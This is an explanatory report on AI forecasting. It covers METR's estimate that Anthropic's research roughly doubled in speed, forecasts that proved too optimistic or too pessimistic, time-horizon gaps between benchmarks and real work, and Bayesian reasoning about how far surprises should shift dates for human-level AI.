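### Is AI doubling the speed of research at Anthropic?

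AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. If this speeds up research enough, AI could improve much faster than past trends suggest. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, trying to measure the effect. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training methods, computing power and AI use. It reported the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

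METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. METR found that Anthropic's models gained points about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who quotes the report at length.

The measurement included models that Anthropic had not released, and adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz thinks that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one big jump, with Mythos, and no lasting change in speed.

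METR then considered its other evidence as well and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, where it is clear whether the model has succeeded.

The ratio would also be high if Anthropic's earlier progress had been unusually slow, which METR gives as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the report, says the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate was 1.4, which still means faster progress but much less than a doubling.

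METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

Anthropic's employees reported a far larger effect on their own work. In informal polls and interviews, users of the best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Such estimates are hard to interpret, and even accurate ones wouldn't imply that research moved 12 times as fast, because it also depends on other things, such as the computing power to run experiments. METR found that AI was mostly assisting people and couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

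METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it wasn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

### What Anthropic left out, and what critics say

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers what kinds of evidence were missing and whether its conclusions depended on them, but the public has to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what caused the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. He agreed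 with many of METR's conclusions.

Mother Jones reports that some critics already doubted whether METR could hold Anthropic to account while relying on its cooperation. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but one of the report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and turned it down. METR says its updated policy would require someone in that position to withdraw.

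METR did criticise Anthropic in a second report published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought that the risk report Anthropic published in August understated how much progress was accelerating. This is some evidence that METR is independent of Anthropic, though a finding of rapid progress isn't obviously bad news for a company that was planning to sell shares to the public later that month.

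The best evidence against a general doubling comes from OpenAI. Mother Jones says OpenAI published richer data on its research later in November, and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. OpenAI's employees also use AI heavily, in many cases tens of thousands of dollars' worth a day. Either Anthropic gets much more out of AI than OpenAI does, or one of the measurements is misleading. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does much worse on real research work than on benchmarks. METR warns that Anthropic's index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check.

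### A speed-up that forecasters thought very unlikely

Less than three months before METR's report, the AI Futures Project had updated its forecasts of AI progress using a mathematical model. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the model implied less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, even under the assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group. If METR is right, that is more than 4.6 bits of surprise.

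In February, the same group had judged that the boost from AI was behind the *AI 2027* schedule, but it now calculated that the boost was five months ahead. Within five days of METR's report, the group's forecasters had moved their dates earlier, and all of them thought AI would probably be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They said METR's report had influenced them most.

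According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that if the report was correct, AI was speeding up research much more than he had realised. He took the report as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating after that.

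METR's report did not surprise Mowshowitz. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, in the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5, and people inside the companies had been saying for months that progress was getting faster. He thinks anyone who changed their mind a lot because of the report had been giving those statements too little weight.

It is too early to count the 4% forecast as a failure, because METR's figure is only an estimate. If Anthropic's progress was only 1.3 times as fast as before, which METR considers plausible, and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, then AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.24, which is within the range Greenblatt expected.

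## Where has AI fallen short of what was forecast?

Forecasters mostly underestimated AI in 2025 and 2026, but several of the best-known public predictions were too optimistic. Most of these were about practical uses, such as driving cars or replacing staff, rather than test scores. Some critics also doubt the tests, because AI agents do much worse on the work AI companies give them than benchmark results would suggest.

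### Driverless cars and radiologists

In April 2019 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. It had none in 2020, and when it began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in each car. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a service with nobody at the wheel in October 2020, but only in some suburbs of Phoenix. Forecasts that driverless taxis would be common by 2020 were therefore wrong, although such taxis did exist by then.

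Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would obviously do better than radiologists within five years. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website by AI Forecast Ledger, counts this as a miss. The number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is a shortage of them.

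Those numbers show that Hinton gave bad career advice, but his forecast was about how well AI would perform, not how many radiologists would have jobs. He also said it might take ten years, which people who quote him usually leave out. A system could beat radiologists at spotting tumours on scans and still be unable to do the rest of their job, which includes advising other doctors and carrying out biopsies. Hinton's advice made sense only if a system that outperformed radiologists at their main task would also replace them.

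### What company heads predicted for 2025

By August 2026 the Ledger had settled five of its 12 predictions and found only one correct, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four wrong predictions were made for 2025 by the heads of AI companies. One in five is not a fair estimate of how often AI forecasts come true, because the site picks the most prominent predictions and seven are still open.

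Musk made the boldest forecast. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that he expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. In his December 2024 post, he called this "increasingly likely" rather than certain, but it was not close to happening. In January 2026, METR noted that models' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software, partly because the models were bad at making out what was on the screen.

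OpenAI's Sam Altman was more careful, writing in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. The "may" makes this hard to refute. He was about right on programming, where people did start giving agents real work in 2025, but too optimistic about most other work, since agents for everyday tasks found few users.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months (by September 2025 at the latest) and essentially all of it within a year. He didn't make clear whose code he meant. Even at Anthropic, Claude was writing a little over 80% of merged code in May 2026, eight months after the deadline, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so Amodei was right to expect a very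 fast rise, but it was slower than he predicted.

AI can also write most of the code without doing most of the work. In July 2026 METR calculated how much more productive Anthropic's researchers had become, given that the company's contributors were producing eight times as much code as before. In the simplest version of the calculation, the researchers' productivity rose by a factor of 8^β, where β is the share of their time that coding used to take. If coding took a quarter of their time, they became about 1.7 times as productive, and if it took half, about 2.8 times.

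Some expectations about test results were also too high. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled seeing fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so models probably reached eight hours about six months late. The date is uncertain because METR's range for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

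### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran to find out how much AI tools helped skilled programmers. Unlike most earlier studies, the trial used real tasks from live projects instead of made-up exercises. The 16 developers had worked for years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. Each developer listed tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

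The table shows how long a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take with it, according to each group and to METR's measurements.

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the trial | 76 |
| Outside experts in economics | 61 |
| Outside experts in machine learning | 62 |
| Developers, after the trial | 80 |
| METR's measurement | 119 |

All three groups expected AI to save time, but the work took longer with it. The outside experts were further off than the developers. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison asked Nate Rush, a co-author of the trial, why the developers still believed afterwards that AI had helped. Rush said the study couldn't fully explain it. If people can be this wrong about their own recent work, surveys that ask users how much AI helps them are poor evidence, including the polls in which Anthropic's employees estimated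 a 12-fold effect.

The trial was small, and its participants knew their code so well that AI may have had little to add. The tools have also improved a lot since. METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, and its raw data imply a speed-up of about 6%. But in February 2026 METR called these data unreliable, because more and more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Those developers probably gain more from AI than most, so their absence makes the speed-up look too small. According to METR's progress report from the same month, developers also held back some tasks, and some ran several agents at once. METR, quoted by the blog Birchtree, thought developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but had "only very weak evidence" of how much faster.

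A METR researcher had an AI model review 5,305 records of work that seven of METR's technical staff did with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026, and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, AI made the work between 1.5 and 13 times as fast, depending on the person. The researcher thinks the true gain is much smaller, because people give agents the tasks that suit agents, including some that they wouldn't have bothered to do by hand.

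The forecasts for early 2025 were therefore clearly wrong, but the 19% slowdown is no longer a good guide to how AI affects programmers' speed. Nobody has yet measured the current effect with a method as reliable as the original trial's.

### Where are the growth and the job losses?

The commentator Richard Hanania distinguishes the prediction that AI will get much better very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly proved right, which makes it more puzzling to him that there has been so little economic growth, job loss or change in daily life.

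The lack of large economic effects so far is puzzling mainly for people who expected AI to cause disruption quickly, as Musk and Hinton did. Todd expected capabilities to grow quickly without large economic effects by now, and he has been right about the economy.

The most common reply to Hanania is that AI revenue is growing fast. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $100 billion a year, and customers would be unlikely to pay that much for useless tools. But the US economy produces more than $30 trillion a year, so even if every customer were American, these payments would be only about 0.3% of output. If the tools were worth three times what customers paid, the benefit would be about 1% of output, spread over several years, which would be hard to see in growth statistics. If revenue kept tripling each year, the payments alone would reach almost 3% of output by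 mid-2028, and a lack of visible effects would be much harder to explain.

Another reply is that companies take time to make use of new technology. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record for AI autonomy won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. One expert on the LEAP panel, quoted by Gizmodo, suspects that the economy contains thousands or even millions of bottlenecks that will show up only when everything around them gets much faster. Another thinks radical change in major systems takes longer than four or five years.

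Unreliability may explain part of the delay. Epoch AI notes that when the best models could complete tasks that take people about an hour 50% of the time, they reached 80% success only on tasks of around 15 minutes, and that real tasks often require success rates of 95% or more. A business that needs that level of reliability must either give AI only very short tasks or pay someone to check the results.

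If slow adoption fully explained the shortfall, AI should already be doing most of the work in places that adopted it eagerly. AI companies are the obvious place to check, since they have the newest models and strong reasons to use them.

### How long a task can AI do at OpenAI and Google?

OpenAI and Google have published data on how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths that the companies' own researchers give them. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these data to calculate an 80% time horizon, the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible tasks and for faulty tools.

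Naam then used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate what the 80% horizon would be on METR's benchmark, because among the models METR has tested, that horizon doubled for about every five extra points on the index. The estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which were 33 and 41 times the real-work horizons at those companies. By the same comparison, the horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

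Some of this gap is not surprising. By Naam's account, an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, which would still leave a factor of three or four to explain. METR's figures for how long people take are also imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in them could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Even if both corrections were as large as possible and both narrowed the gap, together they would account for a factor of 23, which is less than the full factor of 33.

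The rest probably comes from differences between METR's tasks and ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes through METR's own list: a computer can score every task, no task requires working with other agents, and few involve scarce resources or penalties for mistakes. Lee adds that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well.

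METR has started testing this kind of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), covers longer and more open-ended tasks than before. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at test design too. METR rated the best recent designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

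An experiment on a real research project also produced modest results. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model fastest, and they have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the March 2026 record. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. People spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, though METR considers that figure very uncertain.

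### Is the gap getting wider?

If horizons double every four months, a constant 33-fold gap would only delay the forecasts, by about five doublings or 20 months. Naam's case for much slower progress therefore depends on his other claim, that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implies.

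Published success rates give a more mixed picture. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 23% of tasks lasting two to four hours in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March.

Fitting METR's kind of S-shaped curve through the two points for each month gives these rough task lengths:

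| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At a 35% success rate, the length doubled about every four months, as fast as METR's benchmark trend, but at 80% it barely changed. The 80% lengths are much less certain because they are extrapolated far beyond the two data points, but they fit what Naam found. He is probably right that agents are becoming reliable slowly, but OpenAI's data don't support the broader claim that progress on real work is slow.

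One possible reason for the difference is that agents fail some tasks whatever their length. If 15% of requests are too vague, or depend on something the agent can't reach, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to score 80% overall. A better model could then do much longer tasks while its 80% horizon stayed almost the same. Naam tried to adjust for such failures and says his conclusions hardly change.

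Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The real improvement is smaller than it looks if researchers have learned which jobs agents are good at, but larger if they now hand over harder jobs of the same length. The mix of tasks matters because agents succeeded at 79% of those that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

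METR found that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed. This doesn't refute Naam, because the finding rests on an index of easily checked tasks, the kind he distrusts. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

OpenAI's researchers still find the agents valuable. The median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount.

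An agent that often fails can still be useful if its failures are quick to spot. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a task that would take them three hours by hand. The agent succeeds 46% of the time, and the researcher does the task themselves when it fails. If checking the result takes 15 minutes, the researcher saves about 1.1 hours on average. If checking takes an hour and a half, they would be slightly better off doing the task themselves from the start. Programmers can often check results by running the code, but in many other jobs checking takes nearly as long as the work. This may be why AI companies have earned so much from coding while most other work has changed so little.

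## Why have forecasts missed, and should surprise change our dates?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated its effects on everyday work. These errors have different causes, so moving every date earlier would improve some forecasts and make others worse. A surprising test score isn't always good evidence that human-level AI is near, because the same score might have been about as likely if human-level AI were still decades away.

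### Scores that follow an S-curve

Benchmark scores often rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. A forecaster who extends a straight line from the slow early scores will predict far too little progress. Todd made this mistake in early 2025 and says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected it.

It helps to measure progress in log-odds instead of percentage points. If p is the share of problems a system solves, its log-odds are

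ln(p / (1 − p))

A system that scores 20% solves one problem for every four it misses, so its log-odds are ln(1/4), or about −1.39. On a standard S-curve, log-odds rise by the same amount every year.

| Change in score | Percentage points | Step in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 50% to 52% | 2 | 0.08 |

Going from 2% to 4% is nearly as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, and about three and a half times as large as going from 10% to 12%. Todd's shortcut of counting doublings gives almost the same answer for low scores, but it stops working above 50%, where scores can't double.

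If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year and its log-odds keep rising at that rate, it will reach 8%, 15%, 26%, 42% and 60% over the next five years. A straight line through the first two scores would give only 14% in the fifth year.

Higher up the curve, straight-line reasoning gives forecasts that are too high. If the score rose from 42% to 60% in a year, someone who added another 18 points a year would expect 96% two years later, but the curve gives 86%. Something like this may have happened with SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI reports that some respondents to AI Digest's survey expected a rapid rise because the benchmark was on the "steep part of the s-curve". But the best score was already 72%, and a standard S-curve is steepest at 50%. In log-odds, the median forecast implied about twice as much progress as actually occurred.

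In the most famous miss, on the MATH benchmark, forecasters badly underestimated the speed of progress, which the S-curve doesn't explain. Those in Steinhardt's contest expected scores of about 13%, 21%, 31% and 52% in successive years. These are fairly even steps in log-odds, so the forecasters had the shape of the curve roughly right. A faster rise had a precedent in LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release.

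### Old figures and missing improvements

A forecast that starts from an old figure will be too low even if its growth rate is right. When something grows fourfold a year, a figure from four months ago is 37% below the current value. An outdated baseline partly explains why AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue. Some also started from a score of 55% on SWE-bench Verified, because AI Digest didn't add o3's 72% until several weeks after the survey opened.

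Forecasters with newer information can also seem to have better judgement. In the first stage of the XPT, the experts gave much higher forecasts for MATH than the superforecasters did. Steinhardt suggests in *AI forecasting two years in* that the experts may have heard about Google's Minerva model in time. In the comments, a participant in both the XPT and the Hypermind contest gave another possible explanation: Hypermind displayed the current score beside each question, which may have led people who knew little about the subject to keep their forecasts too close to that score.

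Forecasters can also underestimate progress by adding up the improvements they know about, because the list leaves out those nobody has thought of yet. Before the 2023 round, Steinhardt listed several ways to raise the MATH score and could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points. The actual gain was larger, but his forecast still did well because his median was higher than the total from his list.

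### Expecting a fast spell to end

When progress speeds up, forecasters have to guess whether the new pace will last. After AI progress accelerated in 2024, Todd often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends. Over a year, a time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold, while one that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold. A midpoint forecast of 5.6-fold growth is too low if the fast trend continues and too high if it doesn't. The midpoint can be a sensible compromise for someone who doesn't know which trend will hold, so Todd's error doesn't prove that he reasoned badly.

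Some people expected growth in the computing power used to train AI to stop because they overestimated how fast it was growing. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) recalls an argument from around 2018 to 2021, based on OpenAI's estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a single run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so the growth would have to end, and an AI winter would follow unless AGI came first. The commenter says the doubling time was really more like six to ten months, so companies could afford to keep going for much longer.

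Assuming that fast progress will continue can be just as misleading. In May 2025, the analyst who wrote Epoch AI's review expected the best FrontierMath score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, but it reached only 40.7%. He thinks he gave too much weight to o3's sudden jump. o3 scored about 25% in OpenAI's own tests, but no higher than 18.7% in Epoch AI's.

### From one hard task to all the others

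Forecasts that set dates too early often treated success at one difficult task as a sign that the rest would soon follow. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this the "first-step fallacy". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives the example of Deep Blue, which people hailed as the first step of an AI revolution. It also cites the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

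Mitchell thinks people misjudge which tasks are hard for machines because they don't notice how much their own brains do. Chess takes effort, so it seems to require great intelligence, while walking down a crowded pavement seems easy. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that if a typical person could do a mental task in under a second, AI could probably automate it then or in the near future. But some tasks people can do that quickly seem hard to automate, such as a driver seeing that a child is about to step into the road.

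Mitchell's argument has limits, because a conclusion reached through the first-step fallacy can still be true. In 2021 she listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and she objected to describing GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, as a step towards general intelligence. The following year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was built on a successor to GPT-3 and could hold a conversation.

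One way to check whether progress on a task reflects broad ability is to see whether systems that get better at it also get better at others. Deep Blue could only play chess. Epoch AI finds that models with high scores on FrontierMath and on OSWorld, a test of using a computer, also tend to score well on programming and machine-learning benchmarks. Progress on one of these benchmarks is therefore better evidence of broad ability than a chess victory was, although a computer can mark all of these tests.

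### Confusing a test with a job

A benchmark's name can make a score sound more important than it is. Mitchell describes how machines beat the human scores on tests with "reading comprehension" and "language understanding" in their names, and news outlets then ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than people at reading. But a system can sometimes pick the right answer from statistical patterns in the wording, without the skill the test was meant to measure.

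The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about this kind of naming in 1976. He suggested that a researcher who wanted to call part of a program "UNDERSTAND" should call it "G0034" instead, and then see whether anyone was convinced that it understood anything. The same exercise works for benchmarks. RE-Bench contains seven machine-learning research problems. Epoch AI points out that they are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. A forecaster who thought of RE-Bench as "seven tidy problems" would be less tempted to conclude from a high score that AI could replace researchers.

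Too much distrust of tests can cause the opposite error. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and original discoveries. If mathematicians accept the Navier–Stokes solution, the gap was much narrower than he thought.

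### Why benchmarks are a biased sample

Tournament organisers tend to ask about well-known benchmarks rather than tasks chosen at random, and AI companies are most likely to work on the well-known ones. According to Epoch AI, for example, Anthropic often lists SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and some people's job is to raise the score.

Suppose five of 100 office tasks become benchmarks. Companies concentrate on those five, so AI improves at them faster than at the other 95. A forecaster who expects the five to improve at the average pace will be surprised by how quickly the scores rise. If the forecaster then expects all 100 tasks to improve that quickly, the new forecast will be too optimistic.

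This could help explain why Prieto found that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but showed no detectable bias across all the questions. In the first year of Steinhardt's contest, however, forecasters overestimated progress on recognising altered images. Companies may have had less reason to work on that test than on mathematics, but nobody has measured how much effort they put into each.

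### What one surprise is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should change someone's mind. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that human-level AI is close ("fast") and that it is decades away ("slow"), so the odds are 1 to 1. After a new result,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if "fast" ÷ chance of the result if "slow")

Here are two possible results.

| | Result A | Result B |
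|---|---|---|
| Chance if "fast" | 20% | 10% |
| Chance if "slow" | 2% | 8% |
| Ratio | 10 | 1.25 |
| Probability of "fast" afterwards | 91% | 56% |

Beforehand, this person would have given A an 11% chance and B a 9% chance. B is therefore slightly more surprising, but it hardly changes their mind, because it was unlikely on either view. A result is evidence only if it is more likely on one view than on the other, and a very surprising result can be equally likely on both.

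Many benchmark results may be weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI points out that people can expect human-level AI to take a long time without expecting benchmark scores to rise slowly, because they may think the scores mean less. According to Epoch AI, this is a crucial difference between Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that it is decades away. If Erdil thinks high scores are likely whether AGI is near or decades away, a high score gives him little reason to change his date.

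This may be why AI Digest's respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores no more accurately than the others. If fast-rising scores were strong evidence for early HLMI, the people who expected it early should have predicted those scores clearly better. Success on messy, unfamiliar work would be better evidence, because people who distrust benchmarks would not expect that success so soon.

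### Was progress surprising, or were the forecasts poor?

After the first results of his contest, Steinhardt asked whether progress had been surprising or the forecasters had just done a bad job. He concluded that progress had been surprising, even allowing for the contest's weaknesses, because better-paid forecasters and Steinhardt himself had also expected much lower MATH scores.

Poor forecasting is a better explanation for Hypermind's miss on MMLU the following year, because Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd both came close with less information. No group is known to have come close to predicting the 2022 MATH score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tracking the calibration of researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets separately on near-term questions, which would make such comparisons easier.

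A failed forecast is weaker evidence against a view if the view's supporters made the forecast carelessly. In the example above, the 2% chance of result A under "slow" might be a careless estimate. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it should have been 15%. The chance of A under "slow" then averages 5.9%, and seeing A raises the probability of "fast" to 77% instead of 91%.

### Earlier dates, or less trust in detailed models?

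People who discussed Steinhardt's results in 2022 drew two lessons from them. One was that if AI keeps progressing faster than forecasters expect, human-level AI will probably come sooner than they expect. The other was that detailed reasoning about AI had failed, so forecasters should rely more on how long other technologies took.

These lessons can move a forecast in opposite directions. One participant made a rough list of how long past grand technical challenges had taken to solve, and got a median wait of about 35 years for human-level AI. Another, who relied more on reasoning about AI itself, had a median of about 28 years, already shortened because of MATH. If surprise at the fast progress had led the second person to adopt the first person's method, their median wait would have grown by about seven years.

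AI Digest's survey suggests that different questions need different corrections. On each question, about a third of respondents gave a range they were 80% confident contained the answer. Those ranges contained the answer 70% to 87% of the time on the five benchmarks, averaging 81%, but only 58% of the time on revenue. These respondents had little reason to widen their benchmark ranges in general, but good reason to expect more revenue and be less sure of the figure. The survey covered only seven questions from one year, and a single unexpected event could have affected several of them.

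The right correction also depends on whose forecast it is. Todd estimates that when the heads of AI companies said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Applying the superforecasters' correction to them would make their dates even more premature.

Forecasters who base their date for human-level AI largely on benchmark scores should move it earlier if the scores repeatedly exceed their predictions. The same scores justify a much smaller change for forecasters who think the main obstacle is reliability in real jobs. Both groups may need to consider whether their detailed models left something out, but forecasting from a list of unrelated technologies instead would discard most of what they know about AI.

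### Can forecasters expect to be surprised?

If forecasters have so often expected AI progress to be too slow, anyone who expects the next surprise to be in the same direction should change their forecast now. Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Before people see new evidence, the average of the probabilities they might hold afterwards must equal the probability they hold now.

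The person who started with a 50% probability of "fast" has an 11% chance of seeing result A, which would raise that probability to 91%, and an 89% chance of not seeing it, which would lower the probability to 45%. The average is 0.11 × 91% + 0.89 × 45%, or 50%. This person can predict that they will probably move slightly towards "slow", but the small chance of a large move towards "fast" exactly balances the likely small move.

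Carlsmith stresses that people can therefore often predict the direction of their next change of mind, but not its average size. He also says that nobody should think there is more than a 1-in-x chance that their probability for something will later become x times as large. For example, someone who gives human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 should think it at most 50% likely that they will ever say 10%. If they thought it 60% likely, their average future probability would be at least 6%, so they should already say at least 6%.

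People can be surprised by progress even when their forecasts were right. Carlsmith had expected language models to improve quickly, but when he first used one of the new models, "Some part of me was still surprised." He thinks his intuitions hadn't absorbed what he already believed. People in that position may need to take their own forecasts more seriously, but a model that is no better than they predicted gives them little reason to change their dates.

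Forecasters often change their minds too slowly. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) examined forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. If forecasters had used all the information they had, their past revisions would not have helped predict the next one. But in 50 of 51 tests, revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones. The three successive moves in AI researchers' date for HLMI may be another example.

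A steady drift in a forecast can also be reasonable, as *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* points out. Suppose a forecaster is sure that human-level AI will arrive in five years unless progress stalls first, and gives a stall a 10% chance each year. They start with a 59% probability that it will arrive on time. Each year without a stall raises that to 66%, 73%, 81% and then 90%. Their probability may never fall, but a stall in any year would have taken it to zero, so jumping to 100% at the start in anticipation of the rise would be a mistake.

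A commenter on that post adds that a drift can come from counting the same evidence several times. If ten researchers move their dates earlier after reading the same METR report, someone who treats this as ten pieces of evidence will move their own date too far, and should then move it part of the way back.

Forecasters can test themselves by looking at how they react to events they expected. If someone gave an event a 90% chance, seeing it happen should raise their probability of any other event by at most a ninth of its value, for example from 59% to 66%. If a new model scores about what they predicted and they double their probability of human-level AI by 2030, their earlier probability was too low by their own standards.

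## How much can a few years of trend data support?

Many forecasters who expect human-level AI soon are extrapolating from short trends. METR's time horizons start with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) gives a useful series only from 2023. These data are good evidence that AI has been improving quickly on tasks a computer can mark, but much weaker evidence about when AI will match people at most work. Even forecasts of test results depend heavily on which years the forecaster includes.

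### From 16 hours to a working year

In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. A working year of 50 40-hour weeks is 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long as 16 hours, so the horizon would have to double about seven times to reach it (2⁷ = 128). *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a different doubling time for each of three periods.

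| Data from | Doubling time | Time for seven doublings | 2,000 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.8 years | Early 2030 |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 2.5 years | Late 2028 |
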